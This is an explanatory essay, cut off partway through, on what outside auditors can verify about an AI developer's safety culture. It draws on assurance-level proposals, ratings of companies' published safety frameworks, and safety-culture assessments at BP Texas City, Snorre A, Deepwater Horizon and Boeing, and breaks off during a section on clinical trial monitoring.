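# Auditing an AI Developer's Internal Safety Culture: What Outsiders Can and Cannot Verify

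## What an outside audit of safety culture has to establish

An organisation's safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that determine how it treats safety when safety conflicts with other goals, such as speed or revenue. In an audit, an outsider checks stated claims or standards against evidence and reports a conclusion. An audit of an AI developer's safety culture therefore has to establish whether people at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic behave as the company says they do when a safety concern could delay a release.

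Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to use or sell, and they keep most of the evidence behind those decisions in-house. Regulators, insurers, investors and customers see published policies and some test results, but not the meetings where an engineer objected or where nobody dared to. How much an outside audit can learn about such meetings depends on who chose its scope, whether a second source could confirm the evidence, who could edit the report, and what happened after it came out.

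### Where the idea comes from

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a report on the accident. The panel used the term again in 1988 but left its meaning open. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it in full as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants.

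Attitudes are hard to observe, but the panel argued that they produce tangible signs, which an assessor can use to test the underlying attitudes. The panel also expected everyone in the industry to read its description of a good culture and reply, "But this is what we do already". So it added an appendix of more than a hundred questions, many of them specific, such as whether managers can name changes that resulted from safety reviews and whether anyone's attitude to safety has ever decided a promotion.

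The panel meant these questions for self-examination, though, and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist. They work best for people who want an honest answer about their own plant, and a company being audited often has reasons to prefer a flattering answer.

There is also no agreed standard to audit against. Seven years after the definition, the IAEA (1998) conceded that nobody had adequately summarised how to apply the idea in practice. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guidance page from the British rail industry's safety body, lists several rival definitions, including "The way we do things around here", and treats none as universal. This pushes auditors to check particular claims about the culture rather than grade it as a whole.

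Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI companies in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They use "risk culture" as another name for safety culture, and "speak-up culture" for the part of it that lets staff raise concerns without fear. They think culture matters because senior managers make the big decisions, but people several levels below them create the risks and notice them first. Each layer of management in between has an incentive to pass good news upward, so the people at the top may receive only a small fraction of what they need to know.

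### Audits, assessments, investigations and inspections

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Three similar exercises have different purposes. A culture assessment is a judgement of safety culture based mainly on interviews, surveys and observation. An investigation is an inquiry into one past event. An inspection is a visit, usually by a regulator with a legal right of entry, to check whether conditions that day meet fixed rules.

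Suppose a developer says that any employee can object anonymously to a model's release. An auditor asks for the objections and traces what happened to them. Someone assessing the culture asks employees in private whether they would dare to file one. An investigator starts from a release that went wrong and finds out who objected. An inspector visits and checks that the form is there.

Real exercises mix these methods, and an audit of safety culture has to, because documents alone rarely show whether people are afraid. But the differences between the methods still matter for interpreting the result. Even an excellent investigation can reveal little about events that never came to light.

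### Four things to check, and three claims about each

An outsider can reasonably hope to examine four things at an AI developer. Whistleblower channels let people report concerns outside their own chain of management. Decision records, written at the time, show who decided what, on which evidence and over which objections. Board oversight is the directors' power and habit of questioning or overruling management on safety. Incident reporting is the logging and disclosure of failures, and laws in some places now require part of this.

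A company can make three claims about each of them, each harder to prove than the last: that it exists, that people use it, and that it changes outcomes. The company can usually prove the first with a document. The other two need operating evidence, which shows that a rule or channel is in use and makes a difference.

| | Exists | In use | Changes outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channel | A written policy that names a recipient outside the reporter's management line | A dated log of reports and replies | A release the company delayed after a report, with the reporter still in good standing |
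| Decision records | A template with a space for dissent | Completed records, dated before the release, that contain real objections | A plan that managers altered after an objection, as the objector confirms |
| Board oversight | A committee charter with the power to halt a release | Minutes in which directors ask for test results and get them in time | A management decision that the committee reversed |
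| Incident reporting | A written definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting it | A log that includes near misses and trivial errors | A safeguard that engineers added after an incident, with later tests of whether it works |

The IAEA panel's questions follow the same sequence, although the panel did not name the steps. It asked whether junior staff have a way to report concerns directly to the plant manager, then whether staff use the reporting mechanisms even when an error did no visible harm, and then what changed as a result.

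The last column is the hardest to fill in because it involves a counterfactual. A company that delayed a model by a month may credit the safety team when the cause was a shortage of chips. Auditors can settle the question with a decision record written before the delay, but not with a press release written after it.

### Evidence that a bad company could not also produce

The test for each item in the table is whether the evidence would look different if the culture were bad. A written whistleblower policy mostly fails this test, because a company that punishes whistleblowers can publish the same policy. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes related advice from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who recommended looking for conflicts between what people visibly do and the values managers profess, then finding out what drives the behaviour.

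The strength of evidence about a company's safety culture depends heavily on who picks it. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with a good culture acts on 60% of staff objections and a company with a bad one acts on 10%. An outsider who initially considers the two equally likely picks one objection at random and finds that the company acted on it. That result is six times as likely at the good company, so the outsider's confidence that the culture is good rises from 50% to 86%.

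If the company chooses the case from twenty objections, a good company will almost certainly have a success to show, but a bad one will too about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰, if the cases are independent). The same document now raises the outsider's confidence that the company is good only from 50% to roughly 53%, so it is nearly worthless as evidence even though nobody forged it.

Random sampling works only if the records are complete, meaning that they contain everything they should, including what the company would prefer to leave out. If a company acted on two of the twenty objections it received and logged only those two, an auditor who sampled the log at random would find a perfect record. Auditors can seldom tell from the records themselves what is missing. Even an empty log could come from a company with no problems or from one where everyone is too frightened to raise any.

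Financial auditors check that an entry in the accounts is real by tracing it from the ledger to the invoice. To find missing entries, they start outside the ledger, for example with the warehouse's delivery notes, and look for each delivery in the books. For safety culture, the outside starting points might be former employees, internal chat messages, or failures that users reported in public.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several tools of this kind for AI companies: random samples of logs, structured comparisons of public and private documents, protected channels and even bounties for whistleblowers, and compute accounting, which tracks the use of computing power closely enough to reveal an undisclosed training run. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Some of these tools help more than others with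 auditing culture. Compute accounting works because training runs use chips and electricity that someone can count. But when an employee withholds an objection out of fear, there is no record to check, so someone has to talk to the employee to learn about it.

### What a reading of published policies can settle

Most outsiders have only a company's published text to go on. One of the closest readings of such text is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, which are public policies for managing catastrophic risks, on 65 criteria taken from Campos and colleagues. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

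Three of the criteria concern culture, and G42's scores on two of them look odd together. The Abu Dhabi AI company got 90% for speak-up culture and 0% for risk culture, which here means safety habits in daily work. The 90% rests on a few sentences saying that clearly defined reporting channels "will be established", that employees will be able to report possible non-compliance anonymously, and that G42 will address their reports promptly. NVIDIA got 10% for speak-up culture, but commitments such as regular safety drills earned it 75% for risk culture. Anthropic, like G42, got 90% for speak-up culture, but its promises are more specific: protection from retaliation, a route to the board if a complaint concerns the officer who normally receives complaints, and no non-disparagement agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

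G42's 90% score does not reach the bottom rung of the ladder above, because a channel that "will be established" may not exist yet. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, as the raters disclose in a footnote. The 0% score suggests that the raters were not lenient, but anyone who knows the criteria can write a framework to meet them without any employee behaving differently.

The raters scored documents at face value, and they warn that they may overrate companies with detailed commitments and poor follow-through and underrate companies that do more than they publish. Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the usual public summary of a model's tests) after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. They conclude that outsiders can't tell the two kinds of company apart without independent auditing.

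All twelve companies in the sample scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. None had made a public commitment about how it would use a redaction right, which is the power to remove information from an outsider's report before publication.

### How much an audit could conclude, level by level

Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026. Several work at organisations that already assess AI systems, so they have some stake in the demand for audits, but the group is unusually frank about what a weak audit misses.

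They want auditors to examine the company as a whole. An auditor who looks at only one model risks what they call an abstraction error, in which readers mistake a correct finding about a part for a finding about the whole. For example, the flagship chatbot's release file may show no problems while engineers use a more powerful internal model that nobody reviewed. Governance, which includes safety culture, is one of three areas they want auditors to cover, along with AI systems and computing hardware. It also affects how far auditors should trust the other evidence, since an auditor who reads a safety document needs to know who wrote it and what incentives the writer had. Because culture changes slowly, they think a deep assessment once or twice a year is enough, with extra reviews after serious incidents.

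They then define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, the auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on a single AI system. On the organisational side, the company supplies an organisation chart, documents and attestations (formal statements that a given fact is true), and the auditor interviews key staff about reporting lines. This can expose glaring gaps between a company's policies and its other paperwork, but not gaps between the paperwork and what people do, or deliberate concealment. For culture, AAL-1 therefore supports the claim that something exists and very little more. The proposal puts the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 and describes this level as the most advanced practice at the time.

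**AAL-2 (moderate assurance)** takes at least several months. The auditor reads decision records, escalation logs and information on past incidents, and interviews staff across safety, security, policy and product teams to compare real decisions with the written policy. A typical conclusion would be that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. The auditor can now detect sloppiness, cherry-picked test results, and departures from policy in the areas examined, but still assumes that those areas are representative and that the company isn't deceiving anyone. AAL-2 can show that a channel is in use, and sometimes that it changed a decision, but the auditor largely has to trust that the evidence is complete. Brundage and colleagues wanted the leading companies to aim for this level soon, at a cost of perhaps $1 million or more.

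At AAL-3 (high assurance), the lead auditor stays for years, may examine any system, process or decision, reads internal communications about safety, and reviews major decisions as they happen. Someone other than the company pays for the audit. This is the only level at which the proposal lists a company-wide safety culture assessment among the auditor's methods. Such an audit should catch most concealment and corner-cutting, but it could still miss collusion between several parties or tampering with the monitoring. According to the proposal, a very sceptical reader would not rely on it when the stakes are very high.

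**AAL-4 (very high assurance)** requires several independently selected teams working continuously, with unannounced inspections, short-notice interviews and tamper-evident logs. The aim is the confidence that arms-control treaties need, enough to rule out deliberate deception, including selective disclosure. A developer could still evade the audit by methods that no designer foresaw, or through unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. In January 2026 the authors considered this level infeasible and guessed that it could become feasible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They guessed early 2027 for AAL-3, and estimated that either level would cost several million dollars a year.

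The top level of this scale is better suited to auditing hardware than people. Secure logs might one day prove that no chip did unreported work, but they will not prove that no manager privately advised an engineer to drop an objection. Continuous access to staff messages could even make matters worse if it leads staff to have frank conversations where the auditor can't read them. So an AAL-4 finding about training runs would deserve more confidence than one about culture, which would still depend on interviews and whistleblowers. A similar limit applies to embedded evaluators, members of outside organisations who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. They see more than a visitor does, but other people can check only some of what they see.

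### Internal audit as something to check against

An internal audit department tests whether a company's governance and controls work, and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. Banks and listed companies routinely have one. Most frontier AI developers don't say publicly that they do. Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues rated, seven scored 0% on this criterion, and the highest scorer, Microsoft, scored 50%. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could build such a department. The paper connects internal audit to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, but doesn't specify who or how.

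Gomez and colleagues' most useful distinction for an outsider is between kinds of information. Organisation charts and policies show what a company intends, and procedures and system documentation show how it designed its controls. Only interviews, walkthroughs and incident records show whether people follow those policies and procedures. System logs and other technical material can be used to test automated controls, but pose the greatest security risk if leaked. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. An audit of governance documents alone could have passed the company because it had risk registers and incident policies on file, but it had not patched known vulnerabilities.

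An internal audit department leaves records that outsiders can check. The board approves an audit plan, typically for the next twelve months. Each audit produces findings, and the auditors follow up on whether managers fixed the problems. An external auditor can then check whether the planned audits produced reports and whether the problems were fixed, and can retest a sample of the conclusions. This eases the completeness problem a little, because the external auditor can see when a planned audit never produced a report. Internal auditors can also examine material that a company would not share with outsiders. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs.

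Internal auditors are employees, and outsiders may fairly see their work as "marking one's own homework". Their separate reporting line to the board would also be much less useful if the board defers to the chief executive. An outsider therefore learns almost nothing from a long run of clean internal reports. A company with a bad culture would find it far harder to produce a file showing that the internal auditor found a serious fault, management disputed it and the board sided with the auditor.

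## Safety culture interviews and surveys in the oil industry and at Boeing

If fear keeps an objection out of the records, outsiders have to ask people about it, in interviews or anonymous questionnaires. Assessors have done this at several oil companies and at Boeing, and in four cases a serious accident soon followed, so the answers can be compared with what happened. At BP's Texas City refinery and on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, assessors found frightened workers weeks before fatal accidents. A survey on the Norwegian platform Snorre A was favourable the year before a gas blowout. At Boeing, an expert panel was finishing its review when a piece of fuselage came off one of the company's airliners in flight.

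### Texas City: an accurate warning that changed very little

On 23 March 2005 a processing unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, exploded during start-up, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Two months earlier, consultants had given the refinery's managers a report on its safety culture. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes in detail who heard about the findings and what they did.

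The plant manager, Don Parus, commissioned the assessment after a fatal accident in September 2004. He wanted the "brutal facts" about employees' attitudes, according to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*. Consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including 69 supervisors and members of the leadership team.

Employees told the consultants that the refinery rewarded production and staying within budget before anything else. Many said that dangerous conditions they had pointed out were left in place because "the unit cannot come down now". They also felt that accident investigators were too quick to blame the operator. Workers ranked "making money" first among management's priorities and "people" last. The consultants reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and told managers they had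 never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment.

This is about as good as a culture assessment gets. The sample was large, the man who ordered the assessment wanted bad news, and the main finding, that people expected a disaster because the equipment was in poor condition, was specific enough to act on. Evidence from outside the workforce supported this finding. Senior contractors pointed out hazards that they said other plants in the area did not have, and BP's own figures showed that the refinery ranked 79th of 82 in the country for the share of time its equipment was available to run.

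Nobody in charge disputed the report, and Parus wrote that the evidence was "strong and clear" and accepted responsibility. In February 2005 the refinery's managers presented the main findings to two BP vice-presidents responsible for refining, so the warning reached people who controlled spending. But in late 2004 BP's refining leadership had told the refinery to cut its 2005 budget by 25%. Parus argued that this was too deep and won back less than half of the cut. At the February presentation, the managers asked for another $41 million to be restored in the 2006 budget.

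BP's health and safety vice-president for refining later said that the leadership had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because personal injury rates had improved. Those rates mostly capture frequent accidents to individuals, such as falls. Process safety is the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, which are so rare that a refinery can have an excellent injury rate right up to a major explosion. In a summary of the Telos results six days before the explosion, Parus also told his supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

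Bonuses strengthened the effect. Until 2003, the refinery's bonus formula included the rate at which managers completed process safety tasks. After BP removed this measure, the completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. Employees told the consultants that managers watched individual injuries closely because these counted against them personally, while the consequences of neglected equipment might arrive "on someone else's watch".

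Managers could not have rebuilt the refinery in two months, but they could have taken smaller steps. They knew before the start-up that three pieces of equipment needed to run the unit safely were malfunctioning, and the refinery started the unit without repairing them.

An outsider who visited in early March 2005 could have confirmed that the refinery had assessed its culture, that managers accepted the findings and that senior executives had heard them. The outsider would have needed the budget and the maintenance records to learn that little was changing. The board would not have been much help, because the safety reports BP's directors received left out the refinery's three major accidents of 2004. BP published the survey only after the explosion.

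The Chemical Safety Board then recommended an independent panel, which former Secretary of State James Baker led. The panel used much the same tools as Telos, along with refinery visits and document reviews (Rodriguez et al., 2011). According to EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership*, it covered all five of BP's US refineries and found that three, including Texas City, had not established trust between managers and workers, though culture at Texas City seemed to be improving. The panel confirmed part of what Telos had already reported to BP, and the main difference was that the panel's report was public.

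### Snorre A: a favourable survey before a blowout

In 2004, gas blew out of a well on Snorre A, an oil and gas platform that Statoil operated off Norway. The crew stopped production and cut the main power, and all but about 35 of them left by helicopter. Those who stayed broke several safety regulations to restore power, then repeatedly tried to pump in drilling mud, a heavy fluid that holds gas down, until they brought the well under control. World Oil (2008) credits the recovery to their imagination and blames the loss of control on a culture of "business performance optimization" that had absorbed safety-critical work.

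Staff on the platform had answered a safety culture survey the year before the blowout, and the results were favourable. In *Assessing Safety Culture*, the Norwegian safety researcher Stian Antonsen compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout to see whether such surveys have any predictive value. The survey results contained no sign of the serious failings that investigators found.

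People may have answered loyally, or described the platform as they wished it to be. They may instead have answered accurately about whether they trusted their colleagues and cared about safety, and the behaviour of those who stayed suggests that many did. But a questionnaire can't measure whether engineers on a tight schedule properly review the plan for a difficult well. Part of the danger also predated Statoil, because an earlier operator, Saga Petroleum, had drilled the well.

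A third possibility is that the investigators judged the culture too harshly because they knew about the blowout. A comparison on one platform can't separate these explanations, but it does show that a good score doesn't rule out serious trouble.

### Deepwater Horizon: workers who feared the head office

Deepwater Horizon exploded on 20 April 2010 while drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. The rig's owner, Transocean, had recently commissioned two reviews, one of its safety culture and one of its equipment. Lloyd's Register, whose group carried out both, later told Energy Voice in a statement that Transocean had wanted to understand its culture "proactively".

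The culture reviewers surveyed at least 40 workers aboard the rig between 12 and 16 March, about five weeks before the explosion, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2010). The public learned of the results in July, when the New York Times obtained both reports. In *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety*, Urbina (2010) reported that workers saw drilling take priority over planned maintenance. Fewer than half of those surveyed felt they could report a mistake that had created a risk, such as dropping an object from a height, without reprisals. One worker was petrified of being fired for dropping something, not of hurting anyone, since the area below was fenced off.

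The reviewers still judged the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management, but they noticed that the figure on reprisals seemed to contradict their own assessment of trust. This may be partly because workers felt able to raise problems that people on the rig could fix, but saw more danger in raising problems that managers in Houston would have to deal with. An average of the two would look acceptable, even though the second kind includes the expensive repairs and long shutdowns that matter most. An AI developer could have the same split if its engineers freely criticise each other's code but don't raise concerns about a launch date.

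The equipment review supported what the workers had said. According to Urbina, the inspectors found that key parts of the blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, had not been fully inspected since 2000, although guidelines called for a full inspection every three to five years. The inspection dates were evidence of poor maintenance that did not depend on the workers' complaints, which could have come from a few disgruntled people.

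Evidence also came from Transocean's North Sea rigs, four of which Britain's safety regulator had inspected in 2009. The regulator praised the company's training and communication but warned of a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance". SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* reported the findings after someone leaked them to a union. After the disaster, the US Coast Guard also criticised Transocean's "poor safety culture". *US Coast Guard slams Transocean* (2011) lists poor maintenance, inadequate training and bypassed alarms among the reasons the crew could not shut down the well.

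Transocean had only weeks to act on the survey, so it is a weaker example than Texas City of managers ignoring an assessment. But the inspections were already years overdue, and managers could have learned that without a survey.

### Boeing: a panel with the law behind it

BP and Transocean chose to commission their assessments, but Congress required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The panel started work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024, in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

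The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets more than 1,000 Boeing employees do some certification work on its behalf. They approve designs, witness tests or inspect aircraft, but Boeing pays their salaries. The panel therefore needed to know whether they could make decisions that cost Boeing money without suffering for it.

Congress set the scope and the required membership, and the FAA picked the members, who included safety specialists from NASA. One member, the engineer Javier de Luis, had lost his sister in the second crash. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys that Boeing and two of its unions had carried out. It also held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with people at Boeing and the FAA. The Boeing interviewees ranged from factory workers to senior executives and a board member.

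This was far more access than most outsiders get, but it came with conditions. Panel members had to sign non-disclosure agreements with both Boeing and the FAA. The agreements barred proprietary information from the report, and Boeing had stamped the documents it supplied as proprietary. Boeing could therefore, in effect, redact its own documents, but it could not stop the panel from publishing critical conclusions. The agreements also prevented members from having assistants help review the material. All requests went through two Boeing contacts, and Boeing arranged the interview logistics. Some interviewees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand.

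The panel put the burden of proof on Boeing. It asked for evidence that the company was committed to safety above all other priorities, and concluded that the documents, surveys and interviews did not provide objective evidence of the commitment Boeing described. When Boeing couldn't produce measures of whether its reforms had made certification staff more independent, the panel concluded that the company wasn't monitoring this. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to treat unexplained gaps similarly.

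Many of the 27 findings describe a difference between what Boeing had set up and what employees experienced:

| What Boeing had set up | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Speak Up, a confidential reporting portal launched in 2019 | Employees doubted its anonymity, preferred to tell their managers, and did not always hear what came of a report |
| A process for investigating safety reports | A manager with power over pay and promotion could end up investigating a report from their own reporting chain |
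| A separate reporting line for engineers who act for the FAA | Some had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones |
| Safety management training for all employees | Boeing counted how many people completed it, not how competent they became |
| Product safety as a factor in annual incentive pay | It accounted for about 4% of the 2022 award |

Boeing would have scored well on the left-hand column alone. The FAA had accepted the commercial aircraft division's safety management system, a structured process for finding and controlling hazards, in 2020. But the panel found that many employees did not know what the system was for.

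On 5 January 2024, as the panel was finishing its work, a door plug came off a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 flying as Alaska Airlines flight 1282, shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra exit. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, never found the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* attributes the accident to Boeing's failure to give factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow its process for removing parts, which was meant to ensure that they documented the bolts they removed and put them back. The NTSB also blamed the FAA, whose audits had failed to get Boeing to fix repeated problems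 with the same process.

None of the panel's findings concern records of removed parts. The panel concentrated on safety management and certification work, and Congress had not asked it to investigate particular accidents, so this is only a mild criticism. But it limits what outsiders can expect from a culture assessment, because even 250 good interviews will not reveal a missing form unless someone asks the right factory worker about it. An auditor who compared a sample of reopened door plugs with the removal records would have been more likely to find the problem.

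### What happened to the Boeing recommendations

The panel made 53 recommendations and gave Boeing six months to prepare a plan to carry them out. The FAA's head cut this to 90 days, as Senator Maria Cantwell noted at a hearing (Senate Commerce Committee, *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*, 2025). Boeing presented its plan to the FAA in May 2024. According to the FAA (2024), the plan had to address the findings of both the panel and a special audit that followed the door-plug accident.

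In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations and announced that it was tracking each one. Its statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), does not give the number completed. Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* lists investments in its Speak Up portal to strengthen confidentiality and keep people informed about their reports, which is close to what the panel asked for. A new round of interviews would be the natural way to find out whether employees now trust the portal.

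In June 2025, sixteen months after the panel reported, the NTSB recommended that the FAA convene another independent panel to comprehensively review safety culture in Boeing's commercial aircraft division. It also concluded that Boeing's safety management system was inadequate in the two years before the accident and lacked formal FAA oversight, according to its *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025).

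Meanwhile, the FAA was returning certification work to Boeing. From September 2025, the two alternated weeks issuing the final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. After eight months in which Boeing's findings and the FAA's were comparable, Boeing resumed issuing all of the certificates on 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The FAA had also raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 to 47 aircraft a month, according to Funk (2026) in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

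The alternating weeks were a clever test because the FAA could compare Boeing's findings with its own. But the test covered only the last step of production, and everyone at Boeing knew at the time that the regulator was comparing results. It is therefore weak evidence of whether an engineer would hold up an aircraft once the comparison ends. The FAA has said it will continue to assess Boeing's safety culture.

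Other outsiders are less satisfied. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that Boeing had paid a penalty for production and safety violations without a public announcement. In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, citing the door-plug accident and recent reports of shortcomings (*FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, Focal News, 2026).

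### How fear and selection distort the answers

People who fear reprisals have a good reason to hide it from an interviewer. If 5% of a workforce admits to being afraid, the true share may be 5%, or it may be half, with nine in ten of those people hiding their fear. A low figure is therefore hard to interpret, but a high one like that from Deepwater Horizon is more convincing, because fear would usually lead people to underreport.

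Loyalty has a similar effect without any threat. Employees may believe in the company's mission, own its shares or want to protect colleagues from embarrassment. This could be a serious problem at AI developers, where many staff have a large financial stake and some joined because they trusted the company on safety.

Bias can also make a culture look worse than it is. Unions bargain over pay and conditions, which gives them an incentive to publicise discontent, and someone passed over for promotion may remember every ignored warning. The Boeing panel could partly correct for this by comparing the company's surveys with the unions' surveys, because agreement between sources with opposite interests is much stronger evidence than a larger sample from either.

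Managers can hand-pick interviewees just as they can hand-pick documents. At Texas City, more than half of the interviewees were supervisors, who might have been expected to defend the site. This makes the negative result more credible, but a positive result from the same sample would have been weaker evidence. The Boeing report says that Boeing handled the logistics but not who selected the interviewees, so readers can't rule out that the company influenced the sample.

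The legal briefings are also ambiguous, because a lawyer may have told employees that they were free to speak or reminded them of their confidentiality agreements. Either way, those interviewees knew the company was aware of their interviews. An assessor can reduce this problem by drawing names at random from a complete staff list, contacting people directly, and also interviewing some former employees.

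To protect interviewees, the assessor has to remove names and details, so nobody outside can check whether a quotation is typical or even accurate. The law-firm review of OpenAI's board in 2023–24 also relied on interviews, and OpenAI has a rule on publishing what its employees tell outside assessors. Such rules matter because the public learns little from an interview that the assessor isn't allowed to report.

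### Attitudes are not the same as practice

Even honest answers only describe what people believe. In the five years before the Texas City explosion, operators had let the liquid in the tower involved in the accident rise above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups. They did not report this, and managers did not look for it in the computer records. By the time of the explosion, this was probably the normal way to start the unit, so a worker could have sincerely agreed with the statement "we follow safe procedures here".

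The refinery's incident records had similar gaps. BP's databases omitted three of eight earlier incidents involving the same unit's vent system, and the company investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found this by comparing incident databases with equipment histories. An outsider at an AI developer could similarly compare what staff say about release reviews with the time stamps on test results and approvals. An approval that predates the results would far outweigh the survey answers as evidence.

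Interviews reveal more about actual practice than questionnaires do, because an interviewer can ask about specific recent events. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) describes a 2010 assessment of Norway's national rail administration that used both. The two methods gave different results, and Rolfsen concluded that questionnaires alone are not enough.

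The rail administration took the assessment seriously and put significant effort into improvements, but a follow-up study in 2011 found that these efforts had organisational shortcomings similar to those they were supposed to fix. An organisation that manages change badly will probably manage a culture programme badly too. As a small example, the Boeing panel found that the company had revised its main safety management manual during the review period and described the changes only as "Major Rewrite".

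### What hindsight does to an investigation

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know that it happened. It is a particular danger for accident investigators, who search a company's files for warnings and nearly always find some. Employees at any large organisation regularly write worried emails, but investigators quote the ones that came before a disaster, and the ones that no disaster followed go unread.

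Culture problems found after an accident can be misleading, because sites without accidents may have them too. In early 2004, BP's internal auditors reviewed 35 safety audits from across the company and found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 business units. If a problem affects 80% of units, finding it at Texas City explains little about why the explosion happened there. Similarly, British inspectors found a culture of blame on four Transocean rigs that did not explode, so such a culture explains little about why the company's Deepwater Horizon rig did.

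Some of the Texas City evidence survives this objection. In August 2004 the refinery's process safety manager told plant managers that their site accounted for more than 90% of the money BP's refineries had lost to process safety failures that year. The Telos consultants found the workers' fear exceptional compared with what they had seen elsewhere. Both statements distinguished Texas City from similar sites, and both were made before the explosion. To avoid hindsight bias, an investigator can look for evidence of this kind and ask how many other sites would have looked just as bad.

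A culture assessment made before an accident has the advantage that hindsight can't bias it. But the public learned about the Telos and Transocean surveys because of the disasters that followed. Other companies may have equally alarming unpublished reports and have had no accident. These cases therefore show that surveys can detect real danger and can also miss it, but they don't show how often surveys raise false alarms.

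### How well survey scores predict safety

Comparing many sites at once partly avoids this problem, because the sample includes places where nothing went wrong. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) did this for nuclear power plants in the United States and found that safety culture scores were correlated with measures of safety performance. This finding is the best reason not to dismiss surveys because of Snorre A, since a single platform can have a good score and a bad accident even if scores and safety are related across many sites.

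Survey scores can be correlated with safety performance, but too weakly to justify certifying a particular site. Suppose the correlation is 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 40% of sites with above-average scores would have below-average safety, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. A regulator with a hundred plants could reasonably use such scores to decide where to send inspectors first, but an insurer looking at a single plant would learn very little from them.

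The direction of cause is also uncertain. A good culture may prevent failures, but a run of trouble-free months may also make employees feel better about the culture. It helps if researchers survey employees before the period over which they measure performance, but a plant that was already running well may have just continued to do so.

Nobody can currently estimate how well a culture score predicts safety at an AI company. This is harder to estimate than it is for nuclear plants because there are perhaps a dozen companies to compare, they don't report a common set of safety measures, and the accidents that people worry about most have not happened. A survey can still be useful inside one company if it uses the same questions every year and breaks the answers down by team. If the share of a safety team who say they would report a problem to senior management falls from 80% to 40% in a year,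 an auditor has good reason to interview that team next.

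## How clinical trials are checked from outside

Interviews and surveys only work if people are willing to answer. Outsiders who check clinical trials rely more on records that staff make while treating each patient. They compare these records with a plan written before the trial began. Researchers have also run randomised experiments to find out which of these checks are worth the money. Such experiments are rare in auditing.

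### Who checks a trial, and who pays them

A drug company (the trial's sponsor) usually tests a new drug at dozens or hundreds of sites, such as hospitals, clinics or private research firms. The trial's protocol sets in advance who may join, what treatment they get and which outcome counts as success. Each site keeps its own patient records and copies some of the data into the sponsor's database.

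Site monitors then visit, traditionally to compare the database with the original patient records, a check called source data verification. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, describes monitoring as periodic review by people not otherwise involved in the site's work. Central monitors work from an office and look for odd patterns in the data from all the sites. Blood pressures that nearly always end in zero, or patients who vary less than real people do, may be a sign that someone invented the data.

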